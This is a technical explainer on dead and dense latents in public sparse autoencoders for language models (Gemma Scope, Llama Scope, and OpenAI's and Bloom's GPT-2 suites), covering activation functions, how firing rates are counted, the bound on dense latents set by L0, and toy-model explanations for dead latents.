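# Dead and dense latents in public sparse autoencoders for language models

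## Sparse autoencoders and the latents that fire never or very often

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part, called a latent, is one unit in the autoencoder's hidden layer and has its own direction in the language model's internal space. A good latent fires on a small share of text and stands for one recognisable thing. A well-known example from Anthropic's model Claude responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Trained autoencoders also contain dead latents, which never fire, and dense latents, which fire on at least a tenth of all tokens (words or pieces of words). Researchers have suspected that both are faults in training, but this is now disputed for dense latents.

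### Activations and superposition

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a stack of layers as a list of numbers. A token's numbers at one point in the stack are called an activation. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token on its own. Both take their input from a running vector and add their output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, this vector has 768 numbers.

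The residual stream has few dimensions relative to the number of neurons that communicate through it. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model have a hundred neurons per dimension. Individual neurons are also hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

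The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the language model represents, whether or not any latent captures it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using tiny networks trained to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. When all five features were present on every input, a network with two dimensions kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, it kept more than two, with some interference between them.

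In the smallest case, a network stores two features in a single number, $h = x_1 - x_2$, which the first feature raises and the second lowers. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}$ turns negative numbers into zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first feature exactly and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ the second, provided the two do not occur together. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, they occur together on one input in ten thousand. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks adopted opposite pairs like this one as the features became sparser, and more crowded arrangements after that.

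The argument for superposition depends on features being sparse. A feature present on most tokens would constantly interfere with any other feature sharing its direction, so a network gains little by packing it in with others. For full-sized language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) cite published counterexamples but still consider it a valuable account of how networks represent individual features.

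### The autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few feature directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder does so in two steps. The encoder turns an activation $x$, with $n$ entries, into a much longer list $f(x)$ with $M$ entries, one per latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

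$M$ is the width of the autoencoder. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its decoder direction, the vector that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The quantity inside the brackets, $z = W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$, holds the pre-activations, and the activation function $\sigma$ decides which of them survive. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

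$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes using many latents at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. The standard measure of the resulting sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token.

An autoencoder with more latents than dimensions can easily reconstruct its input well, so good reconstruction is informative only if the latents are also sparse. Even sparsity and good reconstruction together do not guarantee meaningful latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, observe that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by scattering latents over the whole space, without revealing any structure.

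Three choices of $\sigma$ account for the public dictionaries.

**ReLU with an L1 penalty**, which Bricken and colleagues used, keeps every positive pre-activation and charges for the total size of the latents:

$$f_i = \max(0, z_i), \qquad S = \sum_i |f_i|$$

**TopK**, which Gao and colleagues brought to language-model autoencoders, keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token. It needs no penalty, because $k$ fixes L0 directly:

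$$f_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest, otherwise } 0$$

**JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$ and charges for the number of active latents, whatever their size. With $H$ as the step function that is 1 above zero and 0 below it:

$$f_i = z_i\, H(z_i - \theta_i), \qquad S = \lVert f \rVert_0$$

If four latents have pre-activations 3.0, 0.9, 0.4 and −1.2, ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps 3.0 and 0.9, and JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps only 3.0.

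Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, motivate the threshold with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes still above zero, when the feature is absent. ReLU turns those small positive values into false activations. Lowering the encoder bias removes them but also shrinks every true activation by the same amount. A threshold removes them and leaves the large values unchanged. However, it makes training harder, because the penalty changes in jumps as $\theta$ moves and so has no useful gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead use an approximate gradient, estimated from the pre-activations that fall in a narrow window around the threshold.

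### What dead and dense latents cost

A dead latent wastes memory and computation, because the autoencoder still stores its encoder and decoder weights and computes its pre-activation on every token, even though its output is always zero. Gao and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in some of their runs, counting a latent as dead if it had not fired in 10 million tokens. At that rate, an autoencoder with 32,768 latents has about 3,300 working ones. Reconstruction was also substantially worse, as one would expect if the dead latents could have captured something. Bricken and colleagues had already met the problem in 2023 and dealt with it by periodically resetting the dead units during training.

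Dense latents, unlike dead ones, contribute to the reconstruction, but they are troubling because they do not look like the sparse features that the method is meant to find. They also use up the sparsity budget. L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so one latent that fires on 30% of tokens adds as much to L0 as 300 latents that each fire on one token in a thousand.

Dense latents are also hard to interpret. The usual method is to collect passages on which a latent fires, often those where it fires most strongly, and look for what they share. In a million tokens, a latent that fires on one token in ten thousand yields about a hundred cases, few enough for one person to read. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens yields three hundred thousand, from text of every sort, and the few strongest may not resemble the rest. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that latents active on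 more than 10% of tokens tend to be less interpretable than others, though the difference is smaller in sparser autoencoders.

A dense latent may still represent a real feature of the model. Sparse autoencoders assume that features are sparse, which may be false for some of them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, point out that a token's position in the text is always relevant to what comes next. For example, a model has to track how far it is into a sentence to predict the full stop. The model might well store such information in a fixed direction at every token, in which case a latent for that direction would be correct to fire on every token.

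### Why toy models help

To judge whether a given latent is a mistake, researchers would ideally compare the dictionary with the features a language model really has, but nobody has a list of those features. Researchers instead use reconstruction error, human ratings, or tests for particular features they expect to find. Gao and colleagues, for example, assembled 61 classification tasks and checked whether any single latent could solve each one, but they acknowledged that this method relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether an autoencoder was working and did not find a satisfactory one. A year later, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that the field still had no consensus on a reliable measure.

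In a toy model, the researcher picks a set of directions as the true features, decides how often each occurs, adds up random sparse combinations of them to make artificial activations, and trains an autoencoder on the result. The researcher can then compare every decoder direction with the true ones. If some latents have died, the researcher can check whether the autoencoder failed to capture some true features or simply had more latents than there were features. If a latent is dense, the researcher can check whether any true feature occurs that often. Neither check is possible for GPT-2, because its true features aren't known.

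Toy models are limited because their results depend on the researcher's choices. Elhage and colleagues mostly gave all their features the same sparsity and drew their strengths uniformly between 0 and 1, a choice they call arbitrary. If an autoencoder is trained on data like that, with every feature rare, any dense latent it produces must be an error, because the data contain no frequent features. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their toy models that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Predictions from toy models therefore need checking against autoencoders trained on actual language models, and enough of these are now public to make the check worthwhile.

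### The public dictionaries

Two of the suites cover GPT-2 small. Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, released one in February 2024, and OpenAI released the other that June, according to the release list on the *GPT2-Small* page of Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. Bloom's model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model weights, describes twelve autoencoders, each 32 times as wide as the residual stream. Each therefore has 24,576 latents, which matches the figure on Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB* page. The OpenAI autoencoders accompany the paper by Gao and colleagues, which concentrates on layer 8. The copies on Hugging Face cover a wider range of widths and locations in the model.

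Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is much larger, with more than 400 autoencoders and over 30 million latents in its main release. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers the newer Gemma 3 models. Llama Scope, from a group at Fudan University and two Shanghai institutes, has 256 dictionaries, with two widths at each of four sites in each of 32 layers. At one of the four sites, the dictionaries are transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input.

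| Suite | Model | Sites | Widths | Activation function | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom's, on Hugging Face | GPT-2 small | Residual stream | 24,576 | ReLU with L1 | 300 million tokens of OpenWebText |
| OpenAI's, by Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | 32k, 128k | TopK | Text in 64-token contexts |
| Gemma Scope, by Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; some layers of 27B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | 16k to 1M | JumpReLU | 4 to 16 billion tokens like Gemma 1's pretraining text |
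| Llama Scope, by He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output, transcoder | 32k, 128k | TopK, then JumpReLU | SlimPajama |
| Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output | 16k to 1M | JumpReLU | Text like Gemma 3's pretraining text; chats for the chat models |

The two Gemma rows show ranges of widths, and few sites have autoencoders of every width. In the original Gemma Scope, for instance, the million-latent autoencoders exist only for three layers each of the 2B and 9B models. Llama Scope has a double entry because He et al. trained its autoencoders with TopK and then replaced TopK with a threshold, so that $k$ latents fire per token on average but the number can vary between tokens.

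Other researchers use these dictionaries as released, including their dead and dense latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) builds explanations of a model's behaviour from the 425,984 latents in 26 Gemma Scope autoencoders. On any one example, a latent can receive a score only if its value differs between two versions of the input, which is true of 10,700 to 31,100 latents. Dead latents therefore never receive a score. Dense latents have many more chances to receive one, and readers of the resulting explanation have to decide what those latents represent.

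It matters whether the failures seen in toy settings also appear in public sparse autoencoders, and whether they count as failures there. Nobody defends dead latents, which are at best harmless surplus. There is a conflict over dense latents, however. Sun and colleagues conclude that they often reflect directions the language model uses and that researchers should not dismiss them as noise. A few months later, McDougall and colleagues trained Gemma Scope 2 with an extra penalty aimed at high-frequency latents. Senthooran Rajamanoharan is an author of both papers. If Sun and colleagues are right, such a penalty risks pushing real content out of the dictionary, or forcing it into latents that fire less often and describe it less well.

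## How firing rates are counted

Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how much text was run through the dictionary, and published sample sizes differ by a factor of about 500. Dense latents are easier to find because they show up in any sample. The number found depends on the choice of text and the treatment of special tokens, and it cannot exceed a limit set by L0.

### The rules in use

Gao and colleagues took their 10-million-token rule from earlier work at Anthropic. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use what looks like the same rule, counting a latent as dead if its frequency is below one in 10 million. However, they measured frequencies on 10.24 million tokens (10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens). A latent that fires once in that sample is just below the threshold, so it has to fire at least twice to count as alive.

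He and colleagues are far less demanding. They call a latent inactive if it does not fire in 100,000 tokens, and they consider an inactive share of around 10% satisfactory, or somewhat more in wide dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues plot the distribution of firing frequencies over 50,000 sequences. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark that builds artificial activations from 16,384 known features, counts the latents that never fire in a million samples, where each sample is one artificial activation and takes the place of a token.

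| Source | Rule for dead latents | Size of sample | Threshold for dense latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | No firing | 10 million tokens, in 64-token contexts | |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Under one firing per 10 million tokens | 10.24 million tokens | 10%, and separately 1% |
| He and colleagues | No firing | 100,000 tokens | 10% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | No firing | 1 million synthetic samples | |
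| McDougall and colleagues | Full distribution plotted | 51.2 million tokens | 10% |

### Rare latents in short samples

Suppose a latent fires on each token with probability $p$, independently of all other tokens. The chance that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

where $pN$ is the number of firings one would expect. A latent with $p = 0.000001$ expects a tenth of a firing in 100,000 tokens, so it looks dead about 90% of the time. In 10 million tokens it expects ten firings and looks dead about once in 22,000 tries. The table gives the chance of looking dead for other frequencies.

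| True frequency | 100,000 tokens | 1 million | 10 million | 51.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.005% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 0.005% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | about 0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.6% |

A latent that fires once in a million tokens isn't necessarily a failure, since it may represent something that rare, such as the name of a small town. He et al. describe their inactive latents as a mixture of very rare features and possible training failures.

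For a whole dictionary of $M$ latents with frequencies $p_1, \dots, p_M$, the expected dead share is

$$D(N) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-p_i N}$$

Each latent that can never fire adds 1 to the sum at every $N$, while the contribution of each other latent shrinks as $N$ grows. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 latents, of which 1,000 can never fire, 2,000 fire on average once per million tokens, and the rest fire often. About 2,810 latents (8.6%) would look dead after 100,000 tokens, but only about 1,000 (3.1%) after 10 million. Comparing the 8.6% with another group's figure at 10 million tokens could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whose training worked better.

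The two 10-million-token rules also disagree near the boundary. Under the rule of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a latent counts as dead if it fires at most once in $N$ tokens, which has probability $e^{-pN}(1+pN)$ for a latent with true firing frequency $p$. For a latent with a true frequency of one in 10 million, the probability is 74%. It would be 37% if one firing were enough to count as alive. The difference hardly matters for latents that are much rarer or much more common.

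In SynthSAEBench the sampling problem nearly disappears. The rarest true feature has a probability of 0.0005, so a latent that fired whenever that feature appeared would fire about 500 times in a million samples. A latent that never fires in that many samples is therefore not tracking any single feature in the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that some of the latents they call dead still fire occasionally. Since no true feature is nearly that rare, these latents are failures even though they would not be classed as dead in a longer count. In a real language model, such latents might instead be tracking very rare features.

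### What else moves the count

The formula above treats tokens as independent draws, but tokens in text are not independent. A latent for a chess opening may fire twenty times in one article about chess and not at all in thousands of others. If firings come in bursts of $b$ on average, a sample of $N$ tokens contains about $pN/b$ bursts, and the chance that the latent looks dead is closer to $e^{-pN/b}$. With $p$ at one in a million and bursts of twenty, a sample of 10 million tokens contains half a burst on average, and the latent looks dead 61% of the time instead of almost never.

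The number of separate documents in the sample matters as well as the number of tokens. Ten million tokens make 156,250 contexts of 64 tokens, the length Gao and colleagues used, but fewer than 10,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens. If each context comes from a different document, the short contexts cover about sixteen times as many documents. During training, He and colleagues shuffle activations from many documents in a buffer, because neighbouring positions are highly correlated. Shuffling also helps a count that stops after 100,000 tokens, since with 1,024-token contexts those tokens would otherwise come from only about a hundred documents.

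Firing rates also depend on the kind of text. SlimPajama, the training text for Llama Scope, includes code from GitHub and scientific papers. A latent for a typesetting command could fire often on that text and almost never on ordinary web pages. Document length has an effect too. The Llama Scope dictionaries were trained on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, and when they were tested on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each, L0 rose from 50 to 55. L0 stayed about the same on chats run through the instruction-tuned version of Llama, except in the dictionaries for the last layer. The firing rates of individual latents could still have changed, because increases and decreases can cancel out in L0.

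Firing rates also depend on whether special tokens are counted. He and colleagues left activations at the start-of-document marker out of Llama Scope's training. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, masks start, end and padding tokens throughout because some existing autoencoders, such as Gemma Scope, were not trained on them. In 128-token sequences that each begin with a start token, a latent that fires only on the start token has a frequency of 0.8% if the count includes that token and is dead if the count excludes it.

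A dictionary can also activate abnormally on a token that was absent from its training data. If 5,000 latents fired on the start token, all of them would be counted as alive, and average L0 would rise by 39 on 128-token sequences but by only 5 on 1,024-token sequences. Counts of dense latents are less affected, because a single position in 128 can add at most 0.8 percentage points to a latent's firing frequency.

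Finally, the count depends on which activation function is used. Under TopK, a latent fires only if its pre-activation is among the $k$ largest on that token. After the conversion that He and colleagues applied to Llama Scope, a latent fires whenever its pre-activation exceeds a fixed threshold, set so that 50 latents fire per token on average. Suppose $k$ is 2 and the three largest pre-activations are 5, 4 and 3 on one token and 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 on another. TopK keeps the first two on each. A threshold of 0.9 also gives an average of two per token, but it keeps all three on the first token and only one on the second. The latent at 3 now fires, and the latent at 0.8 no longer does. If 0.8 is the highest value that latent ever reaches, it is dead in the released dictionary even though it fired during training.

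### The limit on dense latents

The limit follows from the fact that L0 equals the sum of the firing frequencies. With $p_i$ as the frequency of latent $i$, this holds whether or not the latents fire together, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

$$\text{L0} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}(f_i > 0)\Big] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(f_i > 0)$ is 1 when latent $i$ fires and 0 otherwise. Now suppose $m$ latents each fire on more than 10% of tokens. Together they contribute more than $0.1m$ to the sum, and no frequency is negative, so $0.1m$ has to be less than L0:

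$$m < \frac{\text{L0}}{0.1}$$

In Llama Scope, He and colleagues aimed to keep latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens below 2% of the dictionary. With an L0 of 50, fewer than 500 latents can fire that often, which is 1.5% of the narrower dictionaries (32,768 latents) and 0.4% of the wider ones (131,072 latents). Any dictionary with an L0 of 50 therefore stays under the 2% ceiling, however badly its training went. A narrower dictionary could exceed the ceiling only with an L0 above 65.5, and He and colleagues measured 55 on long documents. The ceiling could be useful only early in training, because they start with $k$ at 4,096 and lower it to 50 over the first tenth of the run.

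Real dictionaries should stay well below the limit, because 499 latents that each fired on just over a tenth of tokens would account for nearly all of L0, leaving almost none for the other 32,000. If those other latents account for at least half of L0, the limit falls to 250.

In other suites, a 2% ceiling on dense latents could be a real limit. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, the page for one Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents, lists an L0 of 80.47, so up to 804 of its latents, or 4.9%, could be dense. A dense rate should also be reported with the dictionary's width. Eighty dense latents are 0.5% of a dictionary this size and 0.06% of one with 131,072 latents, although they contribute at least eight units to L0 in both.

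The average firing frequency is L0 divided by $M$, which is about 0.0015 in the narrower Llama Scope dictionaries and 0.0004 in the wider ones. He et al. observed the corresponding shift towards lower frequencies in their wider dictionaries. More latents then fire so rarely that a sample of 100,000 tokens can miss them, so a wide dictionary can have a higher inactive share than a narrow one even if no more of its latents have failed.

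### Measuring a downloaded dictionary

The Neuronpedia page for the Gemma Scope dictionary has a histogram of firing frequencies and lists a sample of 4,096,000 tokens for sparsity. This matches the standard setting in SAEBench (Karvonen et al.), which uses 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText. A latent that fires once in that many tokens has a frequency of about $10^{-6.6}$. The histogram's axis runs down to $10^{-10}$, so if the histogram uses the same sample, any latent plotted below $10^{-6.6}$ never fired.

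SAEBench's core measurements include L0 and the percentage of high-frequency latents. It applies a stricter filter for live latents in its test of whether a language model can explain what a latent does. That test draws 1,000 "non-dead" latents, and Neuronpedia lists its dead-latent threshold as 15 and its total as 2 million tokens. The threshold is presumably a minimum number of firings, which would put the cutoff at 7.5 per million tokens. A latent that fires once per million tokens would then almost always fail this filter but pass the rule of Gao and colleagues. The share of latents that pass the filter is therefore not comparable with a live share counted over 10 million tokens.

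A latent that fires rarely may have no examples on its Neuronpedia page. For one latent in a wide Llama Scope dictionary, Neuronpedia searched 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once every 10 million tokens would have no examples in 73% of samples that size.

Anyone who wants a rate that can stand beside the published ones has to make a fresh count:

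1. Load the dictionary as released, with its thresholds and scaling. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, a model card on Hugging Face, shows the call for doing this in SAELens, an open-source library. The call returns the autoencoder, its configuration and a record of sparsity, which is useful only if one knows what text it came from. Check the activation function too. Neuronpedia's page for the Gemma Scope dictionary gives the architecture as JumpReLU but the activation function as ReLU, and a plain ReLU would count every positive pre-activation below the threshold as a firing.
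2. Choose text like the training text, in contexts of the same length, from as many documents as possible. Use at least 10 million tokens. To have a 95% chance of seeing a latent of frequency $p$ at least once, one needs about $3/p$ independent tokens. Leave out the special tokens that training left out.
3. For each latent, count the tokens on which its output is above zero, and separately the documents in which it fires at all. A latent with forty firings in one document is much less securely measured than one with forty firings in forty.
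4. Divide each count by the number of tokens, add up the frequencies, and compare the total with the published L0. For the Gemma Scope dictionary above, it should come out near 80 on similar text. A large gap suggests the wrong layer, missing normalisation or stray special tokens.
5. Run SAEBench's core evaluation as a cross-check. According to SAEBench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the page for its software package, it accepts any SAELens dictionary and any other object with functions for encoding and decoding. Karvonen and colleagues put the running time at nine minutes for a dictionary of about 16,000 latents on a single consumer graphics card.
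6. Report the dead share at 100,000, 1 million and 10 million tokens from the same run, averaging the shorter counts over many blocks of text. Give dense latents as a number and as a share of the width, with the threshold and L0. A latent with no firings in 10 million tokens may still have a true frequency of up to about 3 in 10 million, or more if it fires in bursts.

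## What toy models predict about dead latents

Toy experiments suggest three causes of dead latents: a dictionary wider than its data require, training that settles in a poor solution when L0 is low, and activations with a large constant mean, which makes latents inactive before training starts. Reviving dead latents would gain nothing in the first case, but in the other two the dictionary is missing features that it had room for.

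### More latents than the data need

Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) describes an early test of surplus width. Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, researchers at this AI safety company, drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space as the true features. Each artificial activation combined about five of them, and some features occurred more often than others. They then trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on these activations, varying the autoencoder width and the penalty weight. They counted a latent as dead if it had not fired in the last 500 batches, or 128,000 samples.

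Dead latents almost never appeared in dictionaries with 512 latents or fewer. They began to appear when the dictionary was too wide or the penalty too strong. At a width of 512, there were none up to a penalty weight of 0.177, which lies inside the range (about 0.03 to 0.3) where the autoencoder recovered the true features best. The researchers therefore proposed using the onset of dead latents to find the right width for real activations, where nobody knows the number of features. Dictionaries with up to eight times as many latents as features still recovered nearly all of the features. Two latents may start to learn the same feature, but the researchers expected the penalty to stop the less accurate copy from activating. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* (2023) later reproduced the toy results and included code.

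The same count gave a very different result on a real language model. The Conjecture team trained dictionaries of up to 102,400 latents on MLP activations from a transformer with 31 million parameters. None of the dictionaries had any dead latents over 3,000 batches. Taken at face value, this would mean the model held more than 100,000 features at that layer. One of the researchers later regretted publishing that figure and suspected the language-model dictionaries were undertrained.

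The loss also had a flaw that may have kept surplus latents alive. It divided the L1 penalty by the number of latents, so at the same L1 coefficient, the penalty for a given amount of activity was 200 times smaller in a dictionary of 102,400 latents than in one of 512. A penalty that weak does little to turn off redundant latents.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that surplus latents can stay dead even if training works perfectly. Its theory leaves out the encoder and lets each latent take whatever non-negative value minimizes the loss on each data point. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus $2\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' values, and every decoder direction has length 1.

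In one experiment, Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross. Only four latents fired, one for each arm, and the other 26 (87%) never did. The decoder bias settled at the centre of the cross, so each arm is a straight ray from the bias, and a single latent pointing along the ray can reproduce every point on it. Two latents pointing in other directions could also combine to reproduce those points, but the penalty would be higher because their combined path is longer than the straight line.

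Whether a fifth latent would help depends on the errors that remain. Suppose the dictionary leaves an error of length $r$ on some data point. A new latent that points along this error and takes the value $a$ shortens the error to $r - a$ and adds $2\lambda a$ to the penalty. The loss changes by

$$(r-a)^2 - r^2 + 2\lambda a = a^2 - 2a(r - \lambda)$$

which can be negative only if $r$ is greater than $\lambda$. A latent that serves several data points is under the same restriction, since it can remove at most the full length of each error. No new latent can therefore lower the loss if

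$$\max_i \lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2 \le \lambda$$

where $i$ runs over the data points. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, a point on the cross at distance 3 from the centre gives its latent a value of 2.9, which leaves an error of 0.1. Points within 0.1 of the centre activate nothing. No error exceeds $\lambda$, so the other 26 latents have nothing to contribute. Dorrell also proves that a locally optimal solution that meets this condition is the best possible one, however many latents one adds.

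The theory allows surplus latents to be dead but does not require it. Several latents that point in the same direction could divide the data points between them without changing the loss. When Dorrell trained ten latents to encode a single number, eight ended up dead, although solutions with more active latents would have been equally good. Dorrell does not explain why training left so few latents active.

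The cross is also unusually simple, because four rays cover it. If the data points lie in many different directions from the bias, a wider dictionary can keep dividing them more finely, up to one latent per data point. In that case, no latents are surplus until the dictionary is enormous.

### Poor solutions at low L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found dead latents in SynthSAEBench when they trained dictionaries to a low L0. Surplus width cannot explain these dead latents, because the recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so every latent could have its own feature.

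Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several kinds of autoencoder on data with an average of 34 active features per sample. They trained each autoencoder on 200 million samples, with L0 between 15 and 45 and five random seeds per setting. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch but lets the number vary between samples, had more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher settings. The increase was larger for Matryoshka autoencoders, which use the same activation function but also train the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents to reconstruct the input without the rest. Both increases occurred even though training included an auxiliary loss meant to revive dead latents.

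Some of these latents still fired, but very rarely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that training had settled in poor local minima, which are solutions that no small change in the weights can improve, even though better solutions exist.

A latent could get stuck in this way because the main loss can adjust its encoder only on samples where it fires. Over 200 million samples, a latent that fires once per million has about 200 chances to improve. At an L0 of 15, the average latent in a dictionary of 4,096 fires on 0.37% of samples, which gives it about 730,000 chances.

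Other training methods avoided the problem on the same data. Standard L1 autoencoders had no trouble with dead latents if the penalty rose gradually at the start of training, and JumpReLU autoencoders had few after Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned the settings. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose latents one at a time by picking the one that best fits the remaining error, never had any. Low L0 is therefore not enough to kill latents, and the effect depends on how the autoencoder selects and trains them.

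A dictionary without dead latents isn't necessarily good, however. The Matching Pursuit autoencoders had the best reconstruction, but their latents matched the true features poorly. The latents of Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best overall and did worse only at low L0, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute to the dead latents. In a second experiment, at an L0 of 25, the other kinds of autoencoder reconstructed better as the features became more correlated, but the Matryoshka autoencoders did not, and they suspect that dead latents were again the cause.

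### A large constant mean

Latents can also be dead before training begins. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with identical settings on several kinds of model. They counted a latent as dead if it never fired on 100,000 held-out examples. Almost no latents were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. Simon et al. traced the difference to the mean of the activations.

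Their encoder subtracts the decoder bias from each activation before applying its weights. All biases start at zero, so at the start of training the pre-activation of latent $i$ is just $w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is its encoder direction. If $\mu$ is the mean activation over all tokens, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

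The shift is the same on every token, and only the signal depends on the token. For example, suppose one dimension of the activations is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a latent's encoder direction has length 1, its signal has a standard deviation of about 1. With a weight of 0.01 on the large dimension, the latent has a shift of +10 and fires on every token. With a weight of −0.01, the shift is −10, and the signal would have to rise ten standard deviations above its average for the latent to fire.

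Simon and colleagues measure the problem with a single ratio:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. The encoder directions start as random vectors of length 1. In a space of $n$ dimensions, the shifts of different latents then follow roughly a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{n}$. The signal of a given latent varies over tokens with a typical standard deviation of $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{n}$. The shifts are therefore $\gamma$ times as spread out as the signals, whatever the number of dimensions.

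A latent is dead by ReLU if its shift is so negative that no signal can lift it above zero. Among $N$ tokens, the largest signal should be about $C$ standard deviations above average, with

$$C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26. The latents that cannot fire are those whose shift is more than $C$ signal standard deviations below zero, or $C/\gamma$ when measured in standard deviations of the shift. Their share is

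$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

TopK makes it harder to stay alive, because a latent also has to be among the $k$ largest on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much that the signals can hardly change the ranking, and nearly the same $k$ latents come out on top every time. The bar that other latents have to clear is then roughly constant. In a dictionary of width $M$, it lies $t_k$ standard deviations up the distribution of shifts, so that a fraction $k/M$ of latents is above it:

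$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{M}\right)$$

This share includes the latents that are dead by ReLU, since a latent that never rises above zero never clears the higher bar either.

With $k = 64$ and $M = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. At $\gamma = 5$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.852, so the two shares are $\Phi(-0.852) = 19.7\%$ and $\Phi(1.568) = 94.2\%$. At $\gamma = 20$, $C/\gamma$ is 0.213, and the shares are $\Phi(-0.213) = 41.6\%$ and $\Phi(2.207) = 98.6\%$.

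| $\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK, including dead by ReLU | Latents able to fire, out of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.7% | 94.2% | about 480 |
| 20 | 41.6% | 98.6% | about 110 |
| Limit as $\gamma$ grows | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

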